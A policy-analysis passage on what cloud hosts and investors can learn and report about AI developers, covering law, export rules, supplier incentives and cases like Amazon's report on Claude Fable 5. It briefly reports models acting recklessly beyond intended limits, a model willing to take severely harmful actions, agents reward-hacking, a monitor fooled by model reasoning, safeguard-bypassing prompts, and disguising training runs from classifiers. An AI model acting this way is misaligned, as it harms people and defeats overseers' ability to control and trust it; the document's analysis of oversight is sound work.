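Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor as well as its host, was the first to notice a different problem. In autumn 2024, its security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the service that lets customers' software use its models. Microsoft told OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). The public learned of it in late January 2025, after DeepSeek had released its R1 model.

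OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Microsoft declined to comment, and it is unclear how long the extraction had gone on before its researchers noticed.

Microsoft's researchers presumably relied on records of how customers were using the API. Electricity readings would not have helped, because chips do the same work for a customer who is copying a model as for one who is using it normally. Microsoft warned OpenAI well before the press reported the story, so this is the best evidence among the four incidents that a supplier can give early notice. But the researchers were protecting a commercial product. The case matters for safety mainly because a model trained on another model's answers can gain some of that model's abilities without its safeguards.

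### The Israeli military's data on Azure

Microsoft was much slower to learn what one of its cloud customers was doing. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had reportedly done so since 2022 (The Decoder, *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*). Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this kind of surveillance, and nine days after The Guardian's report the company opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out (Microsoft, 2025).

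The journalists noticed the storage about three years after it began, and Microsoft had records of it throughout. Leaked documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. In May 2025, three months before The Guardian's report, Microsoft said earlier reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

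On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft (2025) said it had found evidence supporting parts of it, including information about the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft found this in its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. It also disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

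The reviewers had still not examined the data when the review ended in 2026, so they could not say what the unit had stored or how it had used it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Billing records had helped confirm a specific allegation within weeks, but in three years they had not prompted Microsoft to raise one itself. Many customers store a lot of data, so a large bill is not suspicious until someone says what the data might be.

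Some of the missing knowledge may have been inside Microsoft. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies, and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective in checking compliance with AI agreements, because people can explain what a computing job is for, which metering doesn't show.

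### Checking what developers tell the public

One argument for using supplier data is that outsiders have little other information. Governments mostly learn about frontier AI from its developers, and Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers had growing incentives to obscure the truth. Cloud providers keep their own records for billing and maintenance, so an inspector could get a second account of what developers report at little extra cost.

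These records are also hard to fake. A developer that wanted to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations could describe it as something else, but it would still have to rent roughly 100,000 accelerators for a month and use the electricity. It could try to disguise the training as inference, and classifiers have misidentified some disguised jobs in experiments. But it would have a much harder time making a busy cluster look idle on a meter it doesn't control.

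Supplier records are most useful for checking a developer's claims about quantities, dates or connections, such as that it trained nothing above a certain size in September, that it stopped a run on a given day, or that a group of machines had no internet access. A host could show that such a claim was false without learning anything about the model. A mismatch would give a regulator a specific question to ask, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had lied. The developer could simply be mistaken, as Anthropic was when it believed that its test machines were offline. A developer that expected such a check would also have a reason to get its statements right.

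Heim and colleagues argue that old records would also help investigators work out, after an incident, who had done what. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, and a host that had deleted its logs in the meantime could not have helped.

### What computing totals miss

The main argument against relying on supplier data is that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how it behaves, and the amount of computing is only a rough guide to either. Scher and Thiergart, who devote much of their work to detecting large runs, describe the size of pre-training as "sometimes a proxy for risk". They say ideal rules might require developers to argue convincingly that a model is safe before building or releasing it, but nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to make such arguments easy to check. They also expect that governments may need to look at inference and later stages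 of training instead of pre-training.

DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model, yet training it took at most a tenth of the operations that the US once used as its reporting threshold. Models from the same developer can also behave very differently in ways that a host could not detect. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its most worrying incident and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time.

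Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the test was a simulation. It found no single cause for the original behaviour, though it thinks changes to its training tasks may explain some of the improvement. According to Axios, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by exploiting flaws in their environment, which may help to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. A host would measure the same kind of computing work whether a developer was rewarding good behaviour or bad.

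Complete access does not guarantee a correct judgement either. On 30 July Anthropic, which had the full records of its models' reasoning and actions, described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

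This is a strong argument against using computing totals to decide which models are dangerous. It is a much weaker argument against using them to check what a developer says it trained and when, because that statement can be false whether or not the model is safe. The usefulness of supplier data therefore depends partly on what developers promise. Google could help check a promise to delay a large training run. But after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. A host that sees only chips, power and traffic could not confirm this, because it doesn't know which model its customer is running.

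Attestation could fill part of this gap, but inspectors would still need tests that work. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, and that inspectors may remain unable to verify many important properties even if they are sure they have the right model.

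## What suppliers may and must do with what they know

Suppose a US developer rents 120,000 accelerators at a host's site in California and says it will use them for inference. Three weeks later, an engineer at the host notices that the chips' power draw has risen and fallen in step almost since the first day, which suggests one large training run. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 34 per cent utilisation, the job has already used about 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations and will pass 10²⁶ in about a week.

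The host's contract mostly determines what its staff may look at, while contracts, privacy law and trade-secret law limit whom the host may tell. As of December 2026, no US law requires the host to report this run to anyone. But a host in Malaysia could break US export rules by renting a Chinese company less than a hundredth as many chips as this run uses.

### What the engineer may look at

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises in its standard customer agreement not to access or use a customer's content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order (AWS, 2026). The developer's code and training data are content, so an AWS engineer wouldn't be allowed to open them just to find out what the job was. If the job kept crashing the network, the engineer might have a legitimate reason to look at some of them.

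AWS handles account information, such as names and billing details, under a separate privacy notice. Power readings and switch logs don't fit well as either customer content or account information, because the customer neither uploads them nor supplies them to open an account. Google Cloud makes a similar distinction in its privacy notice. It defines "service data" as personal information that Google collects or generates while running the cloud, such as account details and payment records, and it excludes customers' own data. A cluster's pattern of electricity use is hardly personal information, so it probably falls outside this definition too.

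A host can therefore probably run a workload classifier on its own telemetry without breaking these promises. Microsoft similarly reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's cloud use without opening the ministry's files.

The Stored Communications Act, a US law of 1986, restricts the host less than its contract does. The Act makes it a crime to break into stored communications, but exempts access that the service provider authorises, according to the text published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. A host that told its staff to open a customer's files would be much more likely to face a lawsuit for breach of contract than a prosecution under the Act.

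Developers that spend billions of dollars negotiate their own terms. Large parts of Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon or Google may analyse telemetry from the machines Anthropic uses for their own purposes.

### Whom the host may tell

AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. It also promises to tell the customer about any such order unless the law forbids that. A regulator that obtained an order for the training code should therefore expect the developer to learn of it. The confidentiality clause in the standard agreement protects only AWS's own information. A developer that wants its host to keep the size and timing of its jobs confidential has to negotiate for that or rely on trade-secret law.

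The Stored Communications Act also prohibits a company that offers remote computing to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of communications it keeps for a customer (OpenJurist, *18 USC 2702*). This includes material "created by means of computer processing of communications" that the customer sent. Training data that a developer uploads over the internet might count as a communication, and the weights that chips compute from the data might count as material created by processing it.

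But Congress wrote the Act long before anyone rented machines to train AI models, and how it applies to a training run is unsettled. A lawyer could argue that a trillion numbers produced on rented chips aren't a communication in any ordinary sense. A host that built a site for a single developer might also argue that it wasn't offering its service to the public.

The Act treats records about a customer differently from contents. A host must not give these records to a government agency without an exception such as the customer's consent, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2026). The Act lets the host give them to anyone other than a government. If power readings count as such records, the host could send them to a private safety auditor without breaking the Act, but might break it by volunteering them to a regulator. A developer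 could remove this problem by consenting in advance to its host sharing telemetry with a named agency.

Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* reproduces the section of the Act that also lets officials compel disclosure. They generally need a warrant for stored contents and a court order for most other records. They can get the order only if the records matter to a criminal investigation. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, including the types of service the customer uses. The developer in California has probably committed no crime by training a model, so a prosecutor would have no grounds for a warrant.

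US intelligence agencies have wider powers over foreign customers, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners outside the country (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Tan adds that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor the jobs customers run, although they have the technical ability to.

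Trade-secret law could protect information that privacy law doesn't cover. US law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The size and start date of a frontier training run could qualify, since a competitor could use them to estimate when the next model will appear. If the host leaked them after agreeing to keep them confidential, the developer could sue.

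Heim and colleagues point out that the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's main privacy law, protects individuals' personal data and usually puts fewer limits on data about businesses. A European host would need to be far more careful with the prompts that users send to a chatbot than with measurements of the cluster that runs it.

### Stopping the job

Under its standard agreement, AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could expose AWS to legal liability, may be fraudulent, or seriously breaches the agreement. An unexpected training run doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. If the contract restricted the machines to inference, the host could argue that the run breached it.

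AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". AWS will hand over a customer's content only under a binding order or other legal requirement, but it can stop serving the customer after just a government request. An agency with no power to see a developer's code could therefore ask AWS to cut the developer off, and AWS could agree. A developer with a multi-year contract has good reason to negotiate a narrower clause.

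### Know-your-customer rules, 2023 to 2025

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed know-your-customer rules based on this power to cut customers off. A government loses most of its control over a chip after export, whereas a host can restrict or end a rental at any time. They recommended that hosts verify the identity of every customer whose computing exceeded a high threshold, watch for fraud and evasion, and refuse computing above that threshold to companies on the US government's list of restricted entities. They opposed a ban on whole countries at that stage because it would lose US hosts business and push customers towards less regulated hosts.

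Heim and Egan also wanted hosts to watch smaller customers, to catch developers that split their runs. Hosts would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had sold to each region, and would share information with one another about customers close to the threshold. Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, so they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method in which two hosts scramble their customer lists and compare them in a way that reveals only the names on both. A host would then learn that one of its large customers was also using a lot of computing elsewhere.

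Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had already directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US hosts to identify foreign customers and report when one used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules were also to require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers.

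The order had separate rules for US developers, who were to report their own large training runs and the results of their red-teaming, which is testing a model by trying to make it do harm. Companies that owned very large clusters, with a peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second, were to report the clusters' location and computing power. So the host in California would have had to report its cluster, but only the developer would have had to report the run. If the developer had been foreign, the host would have had to report the run too, once the Commerce Department's rule took effect.

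The department proposed the rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues argued that it should cover US customers too, so that the government could check what developers told it. They compared hosts with airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and sometimes refuse to let them board. For most purposes, they thought hosts needed only to keep records and produce them when the law required, but they accepted that regulators might want hosts to report large training runs unprompted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

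California almost required hosts to vet their customers, including those in the US. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered very large AI models. If a customer used enough computing to train one, the operator of the cluster would have had to establish who the customer was, why it wanted the machines and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

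Even under SB 1047, the engineer's host wouldn't have had to volunteer anything, because the bill would have required operators to show their records to the state's attorney general only on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

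The US government returned to the subject because Chinese companies were renting chips that US law stopped them from buying. Tan cites reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese host $1.2 billion to use 15,000 chips. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, released a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

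Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them to a new user or use abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

BIS measures computing in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of nearly 16,000. Multiplying by the number of bits largely corrects for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers.

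The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold for needing a licence at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 34 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would take more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model, whatever they use the chips for. The only exception is for a host that provides the computing solely for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

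A host outside the US has to check several things to comply:

- Who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- How much computing each restricted customer receives, counting separate sites together if they share resources and workloads.
- Whether an unrestricted customer is training or supplying models for a restricted one.
- Whether chips already in the building have changed use.

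The rule can therefore apply to hosts and customers long after the chips arrive. A host that had no part in importing the chips still needs authorisation before using them for a Chinese customer above the limit, and BIS made no exception for US companies' foreign data centres, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Hosts already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

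Suppliers' hardest check is on their customers' own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know more about who their customers serve and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle operators to ask. Telemetry would help little because it doesn't show who will use the finished model.

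If the government punished only people who knew about a forbidden use, hosts and sellers would have a reason not to ask questions. To prevent this, BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Sellers must also get and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation.

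As a result, companies that sell chips and servers will learn more about who rents them. In January 2026 BIS had already told companies seeking to export certain AI chips to China to list intended remote users in some countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister also said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The government could then notice a site with far more or far fewer chips than its power use suggests.

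BIS's legal authority for parts of the rule is doubtful. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the host doesn't ship anything to the customer. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now says its October 2023 rule had already barred some rentals of computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this will surprise companies that thought they were complying, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. A court could narrow the rule, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

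The rule also leaves a large gap in the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A host that rents out chips in California needs no license under the rule, even if its customer's parent company is in Beijing. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably rent chips in the US already, but that most prefer other countries, where US agencies have less power to gather intelligence on them.

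The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote use of a chip as an export. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the act would let the Commerce Department require a licence wherever remote access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not, and it isn't among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as additions to the annual defence bill.

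Tan describes a drawback of cutting Chinese companies off from US hosts. While they rent from US hosts, the US government may be able to learn what they are building. It loses that opportunity if they move to Chinese chips in data centres that no US company runs. Nobody outside the government knows how valuable the information is, but the case for know-your-customer checks doesn't depend on its value, because a host can identify and report a customer without turning it away.

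### Laws that apply to developers

The newest AI safety laws put reporting duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits. These laws can cover Google and Amazon for models they train themselves, but not merely because they rent machines to Anthropic.

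Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to announce that it has begun a training run, so the developer in California hasn't broken either law by starting one, though it may have misled its host. An incident during the run could trigger a duty to report. The host's telemetry might then help the state check the developer's account of the incident, but neither law requires the host to supply it.

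The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the run itself. A developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The run in the example passed that figure on its third day. A host that only rents out the machines has no such duty.

The host's position in December 2026 therefore depends heavily on where its site is and who its customer is. In each case below, the customer rents 120,000 advanced chips for a large training run.

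| Customer | Site | Duty on the host | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | California | None to report the run | Report critical safety incidents |
| US subsidiary of a Chinese company | California | None under the November rule | Report critical safety incidents |
| Chinese company | Malaysia | Get a US licence | Cooperate with the host's checks |
| US company training a model for a Chinese one | Malaysia | Get a US licence, if it knows or should suspect | Cooperate with the host's checks |
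| French developer selling in the EU | Ireland | None to report the run | Notify the European Commission |

### What the engineer could do alone

An engineer whose managers decided to do nothing would have little legal protection for taking the concern further. SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers from their own employer's work, but the engineer works for the host and is worried about a customer. The law also requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The engineer could use it, but a training run in which nothing has gone wrong isn't such an incident.

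Federal trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. If Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rules were still in force, an engineer at a supplier could suspect that a developer had failed to make a required report. Now there may be no violation to suspect, so telling an official the same thing could expose the engineer to a lawsuit.

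The Stored Communications Act makes an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. If the engineer saw a model on the rented machines attacking a hospital's computers, the host could immediately give officials both records and contents. AWS's standard promise to its customers has no such exception. It allows disclosure of content only when necessary to comply with the law or a binding order, and the Act permits emergency disclosure but does not require it.

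## How a supplier's financial stakes affect what it looks for and reports

US law rarely obliges a host to report anything about a developer, so outsiders usually learn what the host has noticed only if its managers choose to tell them. The host's commercial interests give those managers reasons both to disclose problems and to stay silent, and also affect how hard the host looks for problems.

### Which way each interest pushes

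A supplier that owns shares in a developer loses money when bad news lowers the developer's value, so it benefits from staying silent as long as the news stays hidden. It may still want to know about problems, because it can press the developer to fix them privately.

A lender has less to worry about than a shareholder. If a developer worth $1,000 billion owes $10 billion, the lender can expect its money back even if the developer's value halves. It only needs to know about problems that could bankrupt the developer, and if it finds one, it does best to collect its money before anyone else hears. Amazon's convertible notes make it both a lender and a potential shareholder, since it can ask for repayment if Anthropic does badly and take shares if Anthropic does well. Circular spending also reduces what an investor can lose, and FTC staff suggested that cloud companies may use it partly for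 that reason.

A host wants the developer to keep buying. Anthropic can cancel its biggest contracts only after a serious breach, so a host that talked to a regulator might keep those payments but lose the next contract. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic estimates that it will pay Google and other providers another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. If any of that spending is still open to negotiation, Google has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

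A reseller loses its fee on any model that a regulator takes off the market. The loss may be small, because some customers will switch to another model that the reseller sells.

A supplier that competes with a developer gains when the developer's customers leave, so it has a reason to expose the developer's problems. But it may gain more by keeping what it learns secret and using it. For example, Google would benefit most from a flaw in Claude's safeguards if customers heard about it, but if it discovered that Anthropic had a cheaper way to train models, it would gain more from using the method than from revealing it.

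The largest suppliers also train models, so they are subject to government rules for developers. If Microsoft reported a dangerous training method that every developer used, governments might respond with a rule that slowed its own model development. It would have less to fear from reporting a problem that only one competitor had.

Hosts also worry about lawsuits and damage to their own systems. A host will look hard for a model that attacks its network, because its other customers depend on that network. The host has no similar reason to look for a model that flatters users or hides its mistakes from them.

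### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows how large these interests can be. Suppose a supplier already knows about a safety problem at a developer and is deciding whether to tell a regulator. If it considers only its own money, it will report when

p × L > s × d × V + q × m × C

The left side is the expected cost of silence, where p is the chance that someone finds out the supplier knew and L is what the supplier would then lose in fines, lawsuits and customers. The right side is the expected cost of reporting. The values below resemble Amazon's position with Anthropic in mid-2026, when Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion. Three of the six values are assumptions, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate of what Amazon's managers believed.

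| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Supplier's share of the developer | 9% | Bloomberg's calculation from the October filing |
| V | Developer's value | $1,000bn | Press report, mid-2026 |
| d | Expected fall in that value after a report | 5% | Assumed |
| C | Developer's committed spending with the supplier | $110bn | Anthropic's filing |
| q | Chance of losing that spending | 10% | Assumed |
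| m | Supplier's profit margin on it | 30% | Assumed |

If reporting a problem cut the developer's value by 5 per cent, or $50 billion, the supplier would lose $4.5 billion on its 9 per cent stake. Losing the whole contract would cost it $33 billion in profit, so a 10 per cent chance of that adds an expected loss of $3.3 billion. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $7.8 billion. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the supplier's silence would be discovered, reporting makes financial sense only if discovery would cost it more than $39 billion.

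The figure changes a great deal with the supplier's position:

| Supplier | What changes | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Host with a 9% stake | Nothing | $7.8bn |
| The same host, counting its convertible notes as shares | s = 20% | $13.3bn |
| Host with no stake | s = 0 | $3.3bn |
| Rival host with no stake | s = 0, and it wins 2% of the developer's revenue for two years | $2.5bn |

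The last row uses Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. If the rival won 2 per cent of that, it would gain $1.36 billion a year in revenue, or about $0.8 billion in profit over two years at a 30 per cent margin. If it won 10 per cent, it would gain about $4.1 billion in profit, more than it risked losing on the contract, so it would report even if nobody could ever find out that it had known.

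SpaceX is the nearest real example, since it owns a competing chatbot and has no reported stake in Anthropic. Anthropic expected to be paying it about $3.1 billion a month by early 2027, of which roughly $0.9 billion would be profit at the same margin. By comparison, winning 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would bring in about $34 million a month. Even a determined competitor would hesitate to annoy such a large customer. Anthropic also has reason to avoid a quarrel, since PitchBook (2026) estimated that moving to other hosts in an emergency would cost it $3 billion to $5 billion.

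The calculation's most misleading assumption is that a problem goes away if it isn't reported. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the problem comes out later, and that by then it has grown serious enough to cut the developer's value by 20 per cent. Waiting would cost a 9 per cent shareholder an expected $5.4 billion, more than the $4.5 billion it would lose on its shares by reporting now. A shareholder that expects to hold its stake for years may therefore want the problem reported now, while one that plans to sell next month would prefer to wait.

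The same interests affect whether a host looks for problems at all. Suppose a search of its telemetry has a 5 per cent chance of turning up a serious problem. If the host finds one and keeps quiet, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion. Reporting would cost $7.8 billion, so it keeps quiet. If it had never looked, it could plead ignorance, and the same 20 per cent chance of discovery might cost it only $2 billion, an expected loss of $0.4 billion. The search therefore makes the host $180 million worse off on average, before the cost of analysts. The new export rule addresses this for sales to Chinese customers by treating a seller that ignores a strong suspicion as if it knew. No comparable US rule covers a host that avoids finding out what an American developer is training.

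### Evidence from trade credit

Economists have studied how suppliers treat customers they depend on, mostly by looking at trade credit, in which a firm lends a customer the price of the goods by letting it pay some weeks after delivery. These loans can be very expensive. If a seller offers 2 per cent off for payment within 10 days and otherwise requires the full price by day 30, a customer that misses the discount pays about 2 per cent to borrow for 20 days, or roughly 45 per cent a year. *In kind finance* (Burkart and Ellingsen, 2004) notes that a sizeable fraction of firms repeatedly borrow at annual rates above 40 per cent because they have used up their bank credit.

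In *Trade Credit*, Petersen and Rajan (1997) studied small firms with limited access to capital markets and asked why suppliers lend to customers that banks refuse. They concluded that suppliers learn about their customers more easily than banks do, can get more for the goods if a customer fails, and have an "implicit equity stake" in their customers. A supplier that expects to sell to a customer for years profits from the customer's survival much as a shareholder does, even if it owns no shares.

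The $3.3 billion for lost business in the calculation above represents this implicit stake. Petersen and Rajan's results support including it, because they suggest that suppliers are more patient than banks with customers in difficulty. The evidence is indirect, though, since lending to a weak customer is different from hiding information about it from a regulator.

Their point about reselling goods also applies to computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity than for comparable capacity under its long contracts. While such a shortage lasts, a host that lost a developer could rent the machines to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, and the $3.3 billion would disappear from the calculation. If the shortage ended, the host would have to protect the customer it had. A regulator that relied on hosts to report problems might therefore receive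 the fewest reports in a slump.

Burkart and Ellingsen favour a different explanation of trade credit, in which a supplier takes less risk than a bank because a dishonest borrower gains less from diverting goods than from diverting cash. If they are right, suppliers may not know their customers especially well. A host that provides a developer with machines instead of cash takes even less risk, because the machines never leave its building, so it may feel little need to find out what the developer does with them.

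### Evidence from a bank

Banks have something closer to a host's telemetry, since they can watch money move through a borrower's account. *Transactions Accounts and Loan Monitoring* (Mester, Nakamura and Renault, 2007) tested whether this helped one Canadian bank spot loans that were going wrong. According to the 2005 working paper, the data covered 100 small businesses between 1988 and 1992. The bank had declared 50 of the loans troubled, meaning it expected to lose money on them. The researchers matched each one with a healthy loan of similar size to a firm in the same industry with similar sales.

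The bank limited each loan to a share of the value of the firm's inventory and its customers' unpaid bills. Firms had to report both, but a struggling firm had a reason to exaggerate, for instance by listing a bill that a customer had already paid. The loan officer could check the list against the payments arriving in the account. The correlation between changes in the account balance and changes in unpaid bills was 0.45, close to the maximum of about 0.5 that the researchers expected. It was 0.50 for firms that banked only there and 0.40 for firms that also used another bank. Hosts likewise see less of a developer's work when the developer spreads it among several of them.

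The account data helped predict trouble. The researchers counted the months in which a firm had borrowed more than the bank thought its stock and unpaid customer bills would cover. Among firms that banked only there, about three and a half more such months in the last year raised by 32 percentage points the chance that the bank would declare the loan troubled. The firms' published accounts gave less warning, as 16 of the 50 troubled borrowers had reported a profit in their last annual report.

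The bank lowered credit ratings promptly and spent longer reviewing risky loans. Over three years it shortened the planned time between reviews by about 33 days for troubled loans and lengthened it by about 32 days for healthy ones. But it kept lending to troubled firms, and their loans grew on average from C$1.40 million to C$1.94 million over the same period, a 38 per cent increase, compared with 27 per cent for healthy loans. The increase was 47 per cent for troubled firms that banked only there, even though the bank had its best information about them. Of the 50 troubled firms, 36 went bankrupt or sold everything off.

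This evidence comes from only one bank, whose own staff decided which loans to call troubled, perhaps partly because they had seen the excess borrowing. The growth in lending doesn't prove that the bank was lenient, since refusing more money might have bankrupted a firm that could have recovered. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect given a supplier's interests. The bank looked hard for signs that it might lose its own money and used them to ask for more information or better guarantees, but it kept doing business with the customer.

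A bank that ignores a failing borrower loses its own money. A host that depended on Anthropic would have similar reasons to watch Anthropic's revenue and ability to pay. It may have less reason to watch for an unsafe model, because much of the harm may fall on people who have no contract with either company.

### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon went to the US government about Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which Amazon partly owned. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and Fable was a version of it with extra safeguards against misuse. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got around some of these safeguards. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials to share the results, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials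 that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns, according to Nellis's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US governments crackdown*.

The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

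The two sides disagree about what happened in between. A source at Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models but no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Both accounts appear in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

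With the values used above, reporting would have cost Amazon an expected $7.8 billion. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon's own cloud customers lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

Amazon may have gone ahead because the government had asked. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had requested Amazon's feedback on the model, though Nolan says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests for that reason. Amazon wouldn't confirm the conversations, but said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". Hiding a known flaw after officials have asked about it is much riskier for a company than not volunteering it.

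Amazon may also have thought that staying silent would achieve little, because any customer could have tried the same prompts and other companies were already calling. It may have expected Anthropic to fix the flaw quietly, not to lose both models for more than two weeks. Amazon also sells competing models. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, so Amazon could report the flaw without bringing the same restrictions on itself. The evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

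The report seems to have done Amazon's investment little lasting harm. Fortune's valuation of Anthropic at roughly $1 trillion came just after the government lifted the controls, and the company listed in November at $2 trillion. Private valuations don't change from day to day, so the $1 trillion figure is weak evidence by itself, but the assumed 5 per cent fall may have been too pessimistic.

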